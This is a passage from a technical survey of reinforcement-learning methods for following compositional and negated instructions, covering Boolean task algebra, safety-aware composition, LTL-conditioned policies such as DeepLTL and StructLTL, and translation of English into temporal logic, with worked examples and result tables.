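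Negation changes the odds more. "Don't touch the red and blue squares" usually means that the agent should touch neither, which a random agent manages 64% of the time. It could also mean that the agent may touch one but not both, which a random agent manages 96% of the time. Grouping also changes the odds. A random agent has an 18% chance of following "Avoid lava and reach red or blue" if "avoid lava" applies to both squares, and a 28% chance if it applies only to red.

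Even "and" can be unclear when two descriptions overlap. Chan and colleagues point out that a single blue torch satisfies both halves of "Go to the blue object and Go to the torch", and they excluded such instructions. Jackermeier and Abate cite this kind of ambiguity as a reason to state goals in a formal language such as linear temporal logic, where each formula has exactly one meaning. But whoever translates an English sentence into a formula still has to pick the intended reading.

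### Testing compositional goals with a teacher

Chan and colleagues defined "and" in advance as requiring both parts, in either order, and "or" as requiring at least one. They then tested whether their method could handle goals that used these words.

In the Doom rooms, the combined instructions used only "and", joining two familiar instructions, as in "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar". All five objects were in view at the start, and the attempt ended when the agent reached a second object. Small pictures in a corner of the screen showed which objects the agent had reached, so it didn't have to remember them. If it reached two objects, the teacher joined their descriptions with "and". For the negative example, the teacher named two objects that the agent had not reached. The table shows average success over two training runs.

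| Agent | Trained instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher, learned sentence encoder | 11.5% | 7% |
| Teacher, learned sentence encoder | 97% | 83% |
| Teacher, pretrained sentence encoder | 88% | 62% |
| Teacher, one-hot codes | 24% | – |

Five objects form ten pairs, so an agent that walked into two of them at random would succeed about 10% of the time, roughly the success rate without a teacher. One-hot codes had worked as well as sentences for single objects (80%), but 56 single instructions can form up to 3,080 ordered pairs. An agent with one-hot codes has to learn each pair separately, while one that reads words can reuse what it knows about "torch" across pairs. The 97% does not show that "and" is easier than a single goal, because the single-object test had seven objects in random places, some of them out of view. The difficulty seems to have been in steering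 around other objects, since successful attempts took more than 20 steps when the agent had to do this and fewer than 10 when the two targets stood side by side.

The grid task had 21 desired goals. Three named a single square, six used "and", six used "or", and six combined "and" with "avoid", as in "Reach red goal and Avoid any lava". Each two-part goal appeared in both word orders, so the 21 sentences had only 12 meanings. The teacher could also use 17 other goals to describe unwanted outcomes, including "Reach red lava or Reach blue lava" and "Avoid any lava and Avoid any goal".

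Because reaching one goal square no longer ended the attempt, the researchers added a fifth action, "flag", for the agent to declare that it had finished. Flagging ended the attempt if the agent was correct and otherwise had no effect. The simulator also supplied a record of the attempt so far, which the network used to weight the words of the instruction. After the agent has reached red, for instance, the network can give more weight to "blue". With three lava squares on the board, DQN without a teacher learned nothing, while the agent with a teacher learned to perform well.

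For the grid, Chan and colleagues report only the average success over all the desired goals, which could be high even if the agent understood little. For example, an agent might ignore the instruction and stay off lava while it walks to red, flags, and then walks to blue. If visiting an extra square doesn't count as a failure, it would satisfy 14 of the 21 sentences, including all six with "or" and four of the six with "avoid". Its average success would be 67% if all the sentences came up equally often.

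The average is an even weaker measure of avoidance. An agent that failed all six "avoid" sentences and mastered the rest would still average 71%. More importantly, an agent could succeed at all six without learning what "avoid" means. Touching lava ends the attempt, so an agent that reaches the red goal must have avoided lava so far and can flag at once. The policy for "Reach red goal" therefore also achieves "Reach red goal and Avoid any lava". An instruction like "Reach red goal and Avoid blue goal" would be a better test, because touching the blue square wouldn't end the attempt, and the agent would have to know from the words alone that it had failed.

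## Combining solved tasks with logical operations

With the methods described so far, an agent learns a compositional goal by practising it, or by practising similar goals and generalising. An agent can also calculate how to achieve some compositional goals from tasks it has already learned. Suppose it has separately learned to reach anything red and to reach any square. A formula can combine the action values of these two tasks into action values for "red and square", without further practice. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) derives such formulas for "and", "or" and "not", and proves that under certain conditions they give the best possible policy.

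In all their tasks, the agent finishes at one of the world's end points, and the task determines which end points are good. "And" therefore has a narrower meaning than in "Reach red goal and Reach blue goal". It requires a single end point with both properties, and cannot require the agent to visit two.

### Why ordinary action values are not enough

Taking the smaller of an action's values for "red" and "square" can fail to find the best action for "red and square", even though an action that suits the combined task should suit both. This happens in a short corridor where a red square is three moves to the agent's right. One move to the agent's left, the corridor forks, with a red circle at the end of one branch and a blue square at the end of the other, each two moves from the agent. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching an end point adds 1 if it fits the task and 0 if it doesn't,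 with no discounting.

For "red", moving left leads to the red circle and is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while moving right leads to the red square and is worth 0.7. For "square", moving left leads to the blue square, and the values are again 0.8 and 0.7. The smaller value across the two tasks is therefore 0.8 for left and 0.7 for right, so the agent goes left, away from the only red square. At the fork, each branch ends in the wrong place for one of the two tasks, so its smaller value is −0.1. Going back is worth 0.7 for both tasks. The agent returns to its start, goes left again, and never finishes.

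An ordinary action value reflects only the best end point for that task, which here is the nearest good one. The two values of 0.8 come from different end points, but the formula combines them as if they came from the same one. Some earlier methods averaged the two rewards instead, which gives the red circle and the blue square half a point each. If the red square were eight moves away, the agent would earn more by going to one of the others (0.3) than by going to the red square (0.2).

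### A separate value for every end point

Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this with goal-indexed values. Q̄(s, g, a) is the return for taking action a in state s and then heading for one particular end point g, whether or not the task counts g as good. To learn these values, the agent uses an extended reward:

r̄(s, g, a) = r̄_min if s is an end point other than g
r̄(s, g, a) = r(s, a) otherwise

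Here r is the task's ordinary reward and r̄_min is a penalty so large that finishing at the wrong end point is never worthwhile. Without it, an agent heading for the red square might stop at the nearer red circle. The penalty is large enough if it equals the gap between the highest and lowest rewards multiplied by the number of moves between the two places furthest apart, which in the corridor is 1.1 × 5 = 5.5. After each move, the agent updates its values for every end point it has found so far, so it learns about many goals from one attempt, much as in hindsight relabelling.

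The formulas for combining tasks A and B are:

A and B: min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)
A or B: max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)
not A: Q̄_max + Q̄_min − Q̄_A

Q̄_max is for the task in which every end point is good, and Q̄_min is for the task in which none is. The agent applies the formula to each pair of end point and action, then takes the action from the pair with the highest result. The next table shows only the rewards at the end points and leaves out the penalty for moving.

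| Task | Red square | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and square (the smaller) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or square (the larger) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not red (1 + 0 − red) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the cost of moving included, the agent in the corridor has these values for its first move:

| Task | Left, then red square | Left, then red circle | Left, then blue square | Right, then red square | Right, then red circle | Right, then blue square |
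|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Square | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Red and square | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Not red | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The highest value for "red and square" is now 0.7, for moving right to the red square. For "not red" it is 0.8, for moving left to the blue square. The formula for "not" works because it adds the penalty for the route in two terms and subtracts it in the third, so the result includes the penalty once.

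The formulas don't indicate when a request is impossible. No end point here is both red and blue, so every end point counts as bad for the request "red and blue". The agent would walk to the nearest one, because each further move reduces its total reward.

### How many tasks the agent has to learn

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the formulas in Four Rooms, a grid world with one end point in each room. The agent learned two tasks, "a top room" and "a left room". Each room fits a different combination of these descriptions, so expressions built from them can pick out any of the 16 possible sets of rooms, each of which is a task. In a version with 40 end points, seven learned tasks were enough, whereas an earlier method that could combine tasks only with "or" needed 40. Each task took more experience to learn, because the agent had to find a route to every end point, not just the nearest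 good one. The formulas also worked with neural networks in a video game, where an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue squares, or objects that were either blue or square but not both.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that the agent needs even fewer than seven tasks, building on a remark the original team made in 2022. An agent heading for the red circle takes the same route in every task, and only the reward at the end differs. Every goal-indexed value therefore matches the value from either the task where all end points are good or the task where none is. The agent can learn those two tasks, keep a list of the end points that each word covers, and apply the logic to the lists, so "red and square" is the overlap of two lists. Nearly all the learning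 in this method is finding routes, and the logic only selects among them. In their experiments, learning additional tasks did not improve final performance.

### What the proof assumes

The result is exact only under several conditions. All tasks must share the same states, actions, effects of actions and end points. Each action must have a predictable result, rewards may differ between tasks only at the end points, and the values must be fully learned. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also allow only two levels of reward at the end points, which makes the tasks obey all the laws of Boolean algebra, the standard logic of "and", "or" and "not". The formulas hold without this last restriction.

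The method can fail when actions have random outcomes, because the agent evaluates each end point separately. Suppose one action leads to the red square or the red circle with equal probability, and another leads to the red square 70% of the time and to the blue square otherwise. For the task "red", the first action always succeeds. But the agent prefers the second, because it has a 70% chance of reaching the red square, while the first has only a 50% chance of reaching any particular end point. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n end points, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of good end points can have a different best action. With 16 end points there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of values could cover every case.

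In practice the loss may be small. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent's moves in Four Rooms slip at random, the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. They got similar results for most of the 16 tasks when they added rewards for getting near an end point, or let each task end only at its own good end points. In a larger world with 16 end points, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found returns close to the optimum when slips were rare, but the shortfall grew as slips became more common.

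Errors in the learned values can also accumulate. The minimum and maximum each return one of their input estimates, but "not" combines three. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the result can be wrong by 0.3. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect this is why frequent slips hurt the original formulas more than their own version, which applies "not" to a list.

### From sentences to expressions

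In *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to translate English instructions into logical expressions. They used rooms from the BabyAI platform, where the agent must pick up the right object from among distractors. The agent first learned nine tasks, one for each of three object types and six colours, with success rates of at least 99.5%. T5, a small language model, then learned to translate "pick up the red ball" into "pickup_red and pickup_ball".

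T5 proposed an expression, the agent carried out the combined policy 50 times, and T5 learned from a reward of 1 for each success and −2 for each failure. The penalty was larger because "pickup_red" alone succeeds whenever the room contains no red object besides the target, so with a reward and penalty of equal size the model could learn such partly correct translations.

The agent learned 18 instructions one after another. The second took 86% fewer training steps than the first, and the last took 98% fewer. When T5 started from random weights instead of being pretrained on text, the reductions were 6% and 80%. The names of the tasks probably helped the pretrained model, since "blue" is easy to match with "pickup_blue". An agent that fed images and instructions into a single network learned the first few tasks, then reached the limit of 20,000 steps on each of the rest. That comparison is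 uneven because this agent did not start with nine solved tasks. The experiment also tested only one logical operation, "and".

*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later system, which handles all three operations. Its 162 instructions include "pick up a red object that is not a ball". The nine learned tasks have arbitrary names, from Symbol_0 to Symbol_8, so the language model, GPT-4, cannot infer from the names what the tasks are. GPT-4 writes ten candidate expressions for an instruction, and the agent tries each one 100 times. GPT-4's weights stay fixed, but any expression that succeeds at least 92% of the time becomes an example in later prompts.

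This agent reached 92% success, the same as an agent given the correct expressions, so its remaining failures came from the learned policies rather than the translation. An agent without the algebra reached about 80% after 21 million steps. The new agent needed only 600,000 steps to learn the instructions, but it had already trained for 19 million steps on the underlying tasks, so it saved few steps overall. The advantage would grow with each new set of instructions that reuses the same tasks. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues held back half the instructions. The agent did about as well on these as on the ones it had practised, while the agent without the algebra did clearly worse on them.

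The quality of the translation depended heavily on the language model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the agent did no better than the one without the algebra. GPT-3.5 had collected many examples that were inconsistent or too complicated, such as an expression for "pick up an object that is not grey" with an unnecessary clause about balls.

### Two meanings of "not"

Cohen and colleagues mention "Don't start the oven" as an instruction that negation makes possible. The algebra's "not", however, concerns only where the agent finishes. If s_T is the last state of the attempt, "not red" could mean either of two things:

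End elsewhere: s_T is not red
Never touch: s_t is not red, for every t from 0 to T

The formula gives the first meaning. In Four Rooms, an attempt ends only when the agent chooses to stay where it is, so it can walk across one end point on its way to another. If the red circle lay between the agent and the blue square, an agent with the goal "not red" would walk over it. An agent in a kitchen could likewise start the oven and then finish by doing something else.

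The two meanings differ only when the agent can touch the forbidden thing and carry on, which it cannot do on the grid that Chan and colleagues used, where touching lava ends the attempt. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a truck that must keep out of certain neighbourhoods when it carries hazardous cargo but may drive through them with other cargo.

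No formula over the learned tasks can produce the second meaning, because the agent has learned one best route to each end point, and that route is the same in every task. A formula can change the end point but cannot add a detour to the route.

### Adding "never touch on the way"

Leahy and colleagues teach the agent to take detours by penalising it for what it passes through. They set the penalties by repeatedly multiplying R, the penalty for one move, by a number C, which must exceed the length of the longest detour the agent might need. The last column shows the penalties when R is −0.1 and C is 20.

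| Event | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary move | R | −0.1 |
| A move through a region other than the one the agent is heading for | C × R | −2 |
| A move through a forbidden region | C² × R | −40 |
| Finishing in the intended region when it does not satisfy the task | C² × R | −40 |
| Finishing in any other region | C³ × R | −800 |

A detour of 19 moves carries a total penalty of 1.9, less than the penalty of 2 for a single move through another region, so the agent goes around.

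Leahy and colleagues offer two versions. In the first, "minimum violation", the agent passes through as few other regions as it can. The original formulas still work, including the one for "not", but the agent avoids every region equally, even those the instruction doesn't mention. In the second, "prioritized safety", the agent learns each negated task separately, with the heavier penalty for passing through the forbidden region. If the instruction is "C and not A", an agent using the first version may cut through A because that path enters the fewest regions, while an agent using the second takes a longer way around.

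The second version can no longer calculate "not" from other values. An expression such as "not (A or B)" first has to become "not A and not B", and the agent needs a learned policy for each negated part. Even then, combining two prohibitions can fail. The values store only the best routes for each prohibition alone, and the best route that avoids both A and B may not be among them. The agent can then move back and forth forever, like the one in the corridor. Leahy and colleagues can rule this out by training the agent on the joint prohibition in advance or by storing additional routes, and they report that the method often works without either.

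The penalties are large but finite, so they strongly discourage violations without making them impossible. Leahy and colleagues intend their agents to break a safety condition only when they have to, and then as little as possible. The proofs assume predictable actions and fully learned values. The experiments mostly consist of example paths in a grid, an image-based game and a physics simulation, taken from the best of four training runs, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably. The penalties also made training harder. In the image-based game, the agents first learned to reach objects and encountered the penalties only afterwards.

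Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, keep the original formulas but change the state. They add a mark that switches on if the agent enters, say, a blue region, and stays on for the rest of the attempt. "At a button with the mark off" and "at a button with the mark on" then count as different end points, and the agent learns a route to each. "Reach a button and never enter blue" becomes "finish at a button with the mark off", which the algebra can handle because it describes the last state. As with the marks for "red done" and "blue done", the agent has more situations to learn about.

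In a video game with randomly placed objects, the combined policies' average returns were very close to the best possible. They sometimes failed on the harder tasks, such as repeatedly collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares, because small errors in the learned values added up. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) uses the minimum and maximum only to decide what to reach, and uses a second value function to rule out unsafe actions.

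## Training policies on logical formulas with order and avoidance

Task algebra formulas describe only where an attempt ends, so a rule like "never touch lava on the way" needs special penalties or an extra flag in the state. Another approach is to describe the whole attempt in one formula and give that to the policy instead of a sentence. Researchers generate millions of formulas automatically, train the policy on a sample and test it on new ones. Most researchers write the formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL).

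### Reading a formula

LTL starts from atomic facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is on a red square". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time.

| Formula | Read aloud | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| F red | Eventually red | The agent is on red now or at some later moment |
| G ¬lava | Always not lava | The agent is never on lava |
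| ¬lava U red | Not lava until red | The agent reaches red, and is not on lava at any earlier moment |
| F (red ∧ F blue) | Eventually red and then eventually blue | The agent reaches red first and blue afterwards |
| G F red | Always eventually red | The agent keeps coming back to red forever |

"Until" is stricter in LTL than in ordinary English. Someone who is told not to talk until the bell rings has obeyed even if the bell never rings, but "not lava until red" is false if the agent never reaches red. An agent that stands still therefore fails, although it would satisfy "always not lava". The until formula also permits lava once the agent has reached red. To forbid lava permanently, one has to write F red ∧ G ¬lava. The English instruction "Reach red goal and Avoid any lava" could mean either formula.

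### Turning the formula into an automaton

Standard software can convert any LTL formula into an automaton, a chart of states that records how far the task has progressed. The automaton for "not lava until red" has three states, and the table shows which one comes next, depending on the square the agent steps on.

| Current state | Ordinary square | Lava | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Searching | Failed | Done |
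| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Suppose lava no longer ends the episode. In a successful episode, the agent crosses two ordinary squares and then steps onto red. The automaton stays in "Searching" for two moves and switches to "Done" on the third. In a failed episode, the agent crosses an ordinary square, then lava, and then reaches red. The automaton switches to "Failed" on the second move and stays there even when the agent reaches red.

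After each move, a program called the labelling function lists the atomic facts that are true in the current situation, and the automaton uses this list to update its state. The policy then chooses its action from both the situation and the automaton's state, which provides the memory needed for goals with several parts. For tasks that never finish, such as G F red, researchers use Büchi automata, which count an endless attempt as a success if it passes through an "accepting" state infinitely often. Finite tasks fit the same definition because "done" is an accepting state that the automaton never leaves.

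### Goals without order, then with it

XLand, a simulated 3D world from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), used logical goals without any operators for time. Its atomic facts are relations such as holding, seeing or being near an object, and a goal is a list of options, each a combination of facts. One example is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". With about 200 facts and three options of three facts each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. Each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the agent earns this reward at every moment:

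r = the largest value, over all options, of the smallest fact in that option

This reward depends only on the present moment, so it cannot require events to happen in a particular order or forbid something for a whole attempt. If the goal is to hold a sphere and stay away from an opponent, an agent that briefly gets close to the opponent loses only the reward for those moments.

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, trained policies on LTL formulas, which can express both. After every move, a program rewrites the formula so that it contains only what remains to be done. For "A until B", the rule is:

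rest(A U B) = rest(B) ∨ [ rest(A) ∧ (A U B) ]

When the formula is "not lava until red" and the agent is on an ordinary square, "red" is false and "not lava" is true. The rule then gives "false, or (true and the whole formula)", which simplifies to the original formula. On lava, both parts are false, so the formula becomes false and the agent gets a reward of −1. On red, the formula becomes true and the agent gets +1. Either result ends the attempt. Similarly, "red and then blue" shrinks to "blue" once the agent has reached red. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that a policy that sees only the current situation and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers everything.

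The experiments used a 7-by-7 grid of letters, with tasks drawn from more than 970 million formulas about which letters to reach and avoid. An average reward of 1 would mean the agent always succeeded. Without rewriting the formula, a network that read it as a string of symbols averaged 0.32. With rewriting, the same kind of network averaged 0.89, and a network that read the formula as a tree averaged 0.98. On formulas nested up to twice as deep as those in training, the tree-reading network still averaged 0.98, while the string-reading network fell to 0.42.

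The agent gets a reward only when nothing remains to be done, which rules out tasks without an end. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) gives the example of reaching one place and then staying at another forever. Once the agent has reached the first place, "eventually always yellow" remains, and no finite number of moves can make it true. The policy also has to learn from experience what symbols like U mean.

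### Routes through the automaton

DeepLTL, the system by Jackermeier and Abate, leaves the meaning of the operators to the automaton. A search program finds every route from the automaton's current state to success and writes each as a list of steps, with something to reach and something to avoid in each step. For "not lava until red, and then blue", the list is:

1. Reach red, avoid lava.
2. Reach blue, avoid nothing.

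The policy trains on random lists of this kind, starting with single-step lists, and never receives a formula. Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action on 16 complicated formulas in three simulated worlds, with five training runs each. DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, and LTL2Action's from 7% to 100%.

GenZ-LTL, introduced in August 2025 in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the policy only the current step of the list. A policy trained on short lists may do badly on long ones, but a single step is never longer than those in training. To enforce avoidance as a hard constraint, GenZ-LTL learns a second value besides the usual one:

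V_h(s) = the largest h that the agent will encounter from s onwards

The function h is positive in forbidden places and zero or negative elsewhere. V_h is the maximum of h along the agent's path, so success elsewhere cannot lower it. Training maximizes reward among policies that keep V_h at or below zero, wherever that is possible.

The method also simplifies what the agent observes. In one test world, a robot moves among coloured zones and has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL reduces these to two sets, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zones to avoid. "Reach red, avoid blue" and "reach green, avoid yellow" then become the same problem. On the four hardest formulas in this world, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of attempts and DeepLTL in 87%. On one of the four, GenZ-LTL broke the prohibition in 1% of attempts and DeepLTL in 12%.

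### A pair of formulas for each step

DeepLTL describes each step by listing every combination of facts that would complete it, and these lists become long when many facts can be true at once. Suppose a step is to carry a crate but no vase, and two other facts don't matter. Each of those can be true or false, so four combinations complete the step. With ten irrelevant facts, there would be 1,024. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) replaced the lists with short logical formulas and tested the idea in a chess-like world.

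In a fuller paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) developed this into StructLTL. Each step has two formulas, β⁺ for what the agent must make true and β⁻ for what it must avoid. In the crate example, β⁺ is "crate ∧ ¬vase" no matter how many other facts there are. The policy learns a numerical representation of each fact and combines these to represent the formulas. It weights the current step most heavily but also uses later ones.

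In training, the agent receives a random sequence of pairs. It earns +1 if it makes every β⁺ true in order and −1 if it makes the current β⁻ true. It also learns a value function V, which estimates the reward it can expect from a given situation and sequence. When it later receives a new LTL task, software builds the automaton, turns every route into a sequence ζ, and picks the one with the highest value:

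ζ* = argmax V(s, ζ)

For example, the task "not lava until red or blue" gives the agent two routes, one to red and one to blue. If red has a value of 0.6 from the agent's current position and blue has a value of 0.8, the agent heads for blue. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

Jackermeier and colleagues trained each system ten times and tested every policy on 512 attempts per task. In the zone world, they added the rule that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. In the warehouse world, an agent carries crates and vases between region A, region B and a door. GenZ-LTL could not use its simplified observations there, because they require identical sensors for every fact. The table shows success rates on some of the 18 finite tasks.

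| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones: visit red; also visit green and then yellow, with no red before green | 18% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Zones: visit all four colours | 35% | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Warehouse: carry nothing until region A, then go to the door, then to region B | 36% | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Warehouse: put a crate down in B without dropping it on the way | 41% | 67% | 6% | 95% |
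| Warehouse: put a crate down in A and a vase at the door | 6% | 52% | 74% | 88% |

StructLTL did best on most tasks, but it was clearly worse than GenZ-LTL at reaching the three places in order when starting empty-handed.

Another test measured whether the policies could combine facts in new ways. Steps in training joined at most two facts, such as "carrying a crate and in region A", but in this test the agent had to make three facts true at the same time.

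| New task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a crate and a vase into A | 78% | 77% | 97% |
| Carry both into B | 70% | 75% | 96% |
| Carry both to the door | 70% | 57% | 95% |
| Carry both into A and put both down there | 4% | 59% | 96% |
| Carry both into B and put both down there | 11% | 65% | 89% |
| Carry both to the door and put both down there | 12% | 45% | 77% |

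StructLTL's most striking result is its 96% against DeepLTL's 4%, but GenZ-LTL is the stronger rival on that task, and StructLTL leads it by 37 points. On the last task, StructLTL leads GenZ-LTL by 32 points, with a 95% confidence interval for StructLTL's own score of 56% to 93%. The vocabularies are also small, with five atomic facts in the warehouse and four in the zone world.

### When the first step blocks the second

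GenZ-LTL's 51% success rate at visiting all four colours follows from its design. The formula doesn't mention that visiting purple removes green, so the agent has to learn from experience to visit green first. A policy that receives the whole sequence can learn that "purple, then green" has a low value and "green, then purple" a high one. GenZ-LTL instead rates each step on its own. Purple and green are both easy to reach at the start, so it presumably picks whichever is easier to reach, which is purple about half the time.

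Jackermeier and colleagues tested this directly. When the task was to visit purple and green in either order, GenZ-LTL succeeded 51% of the time, DeepLTL 90% and StructLTL 95%. When the task was to visit purple or red and then green, only red was a safe choice, but an agent could not tell this from the first step alone. The success rates on this task were 49% for GenZ-LTL, 77% for DeepLTL and 95% for StructLTL.

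Vaezipoor and colleagues had described the same failure in 2021. In their example, one room contains a blue square and a red square, another contains a blue square and a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent told only to reach blue has no basis for choosing a room, so it succeeds half the time.

*One Subgoal at a Time* acknowledges that solving steps greedily can miss a solution that exists. GenZ-LTL switches to an alternative if a step takes too long, but switching cannot reopen a locked door or bring back the green zones.

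Looking only one step ahead also has advantages. In the zone world, GenZ-LTL averaged 227 moves when it managed to visit all four colours, compared with 276 for StructLTL. On the endless task of touring red, green and yellow, GenZ-LTL completed 4.4 rounds in 1,000 moves, while StructLTL completed 3.1. Jackermeier and colleagues added the purple rule to test planning, so their results don't show how often steps interfere in other tasks. GenZ-LTL, the simpler method, may be the better choice when steps don't interfere.

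### Someone has to supply the detectors

All these systems rely on a labelling function that is always right. A simulator can provide one because it stores the exact position of everything. A physical robot would need a detector for each fact, and the automaton makes detection errors hard to undo. Suppose a lava detector gives a false alarm on 1% of moves. Over 25 moves, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. A single false alarm puts the automaton in "Failed" permanently. If the detector misses real lava, the automaton doesn't enter "Failed", and in training the agent may earn +1 for an attempt that broke the rule.

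Jackermeier and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation, and suggest learning the labelling function or using pretrained models as detectors. The pretrained models used to judge robot videos often classify unfinished attempts as successful, so they would need checking first. The vocabulary is also fixed, so no formula can mention "fragile" unless someone has built a detector for it.

Building the automaton is a smaller burden. Its size can grow extremely fast with the length of the formula in the worst case, but in the warehouse tests, converting the formula took about 0.4 seconds, once per task.

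### Translating English into formulas

People give instructions in English, so a person or a program has to translate them into formulas. The translator has to find the phrases that state facts, arrange them with the right operators, and match each phrase to a fact the world's detectors can recognize. For example, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass). Many translation systems report accuracies above 90%, but *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that such figures usually leave out the matching step. Existing systems did the first two steps well but the matching badly, so their accuracy fell severely when a test included it.

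The benchmark also deliberately tests whether a translator can choose between two meanings of "avoid". In its search-and-rescue world, "avoid" is the name of an action, so "stay away from the active gas leak" becomes avoid(active_gas_leak). Elsewhere, it usually calls for the operators "always not".

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including robotics and aerospace. Its formulas had exactly the intended meaning only 28% of the time, counting a formula as wrong if it differed in even one unusual case. In 86% of cases, the output passed an automatic check that some sequence of events could satisfy it and another could violate it. This check catches contradictions and formulas that are always true, but not wrong meanings, so it would accept "eventually lava" as a translation of "never touch lava".

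General-purpose language models may do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, translate 15 software requirements. They judged the results good enough for the models to assist a human specialist.

None of these three studies ran an agent on the translated formulas, but the definitions show what particular errors would do. If a translator drops the first condition of "not lava until red", the formula becomes "eventually red", and the agent may take a shortcut through the lava. A translator might also reverse the two halves of "whenever you pick up a crate, take it to B" to give "whenever you are in B, pick up a crate afterwards", which an agent can satisfy by carrying crates anywhere except B. In both cases the automaton for the wrong formula ends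 in success, so the policy's success rate would not reveal the mistake. A better policy would not correct these errors. If a translator gets 60% of instructions right and the policy carries out 95% of its formulas, the combined system can be relied on for only about 57% of instructions.

One safeguard is to show the person what the formula means before the agent acts. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain which part of its formula each phrase became, and NeuroNL2LTL can turn a formula back into English. Turning the formula back into English seems safer when the translator has misread the sentence, because it starts from the formula the agent will follow.

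## Following prohibitions given in ordinary language

If a policy can directly obey words like "not", "except" and "avoid", nobody has to translate the English into formulas. These words can exclude an option or forbid an event throughout the attempt. "Place any food except the chips on the plate" excludes an option. If the table holds chips, fries and a hamburger, the robot can obey by picking the fries or the hamburger. "Reach red without touching lava" forbids an event, and no choice of target can guarantee that the agent avoids lava on the way. The same difference between ending elsewhere and never touching something arose with value composition. StructLTL can avoid events if a formula states the rule and a simulator reports every violation, but an agent given only an English sentence first has to learn what the sentence forbids.

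### When "not copper" becomes a name

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D room that always contained two objects. For "find a box", it earned a reward by walking up to the box and looking at it. For "find not a box", it had to find the other object. The agent practised the positive instruction with every object, and the negated instruction with only some. The researchers then tested the negated instruction with the remaining objects, where guessing would succeed half the time.

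After practising "not" with 6 objects, the agent followed 40% of the new negated instructions, so it went to the forbidden object more often than to the permitted one. It followed 60% after practising with 40 objects and 78% with 100. The agent applied other words to new cases much more easily. For example, it could lift objects with almost perfect accuracy when it had only practised finding them.

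Hill and colleagues suspected that the agent was learning each negated phrase as a whole. If it practises with a box, a ball and a hat, it can learn "not a box" as a phrase meaning "a ball or a hat". This works in training, where the agent with 6 objects scored 100%, but it doesn't help with "not a spoon" if the agent hasn't practised with a spoon.

*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) describes a test that can expose this misreading. Agents moved around a grid and received instructions such as "get something different from copper", shown as a picture of the object followed by a symbol for "not". The test maps held two unfamiliar objects, one worth +1 and the other −1. If gold is the good object and mud the bad one, "not mud" is a reliable instruction, while "not gold" is deceptive because following it leads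 the agent to the mud. All the instructions in training were reliable, so the agents never learned to disregard deceptive ones. An agent that understands "not" should therefore score well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores the instruction should score the same with both.

The table shows average rewards with negated instructions, on a scale where an agent that moves at random scores 1.

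| Image network | Objects used to practise "not" | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Atari network | 6 | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Standard Atari network | 20 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| ResNet, stopped early | 20 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| ResNet, trained to the end | 20 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Network matched to the grid | 6 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| Network matched to the grid | 20 | 4.40 | 0.14 |

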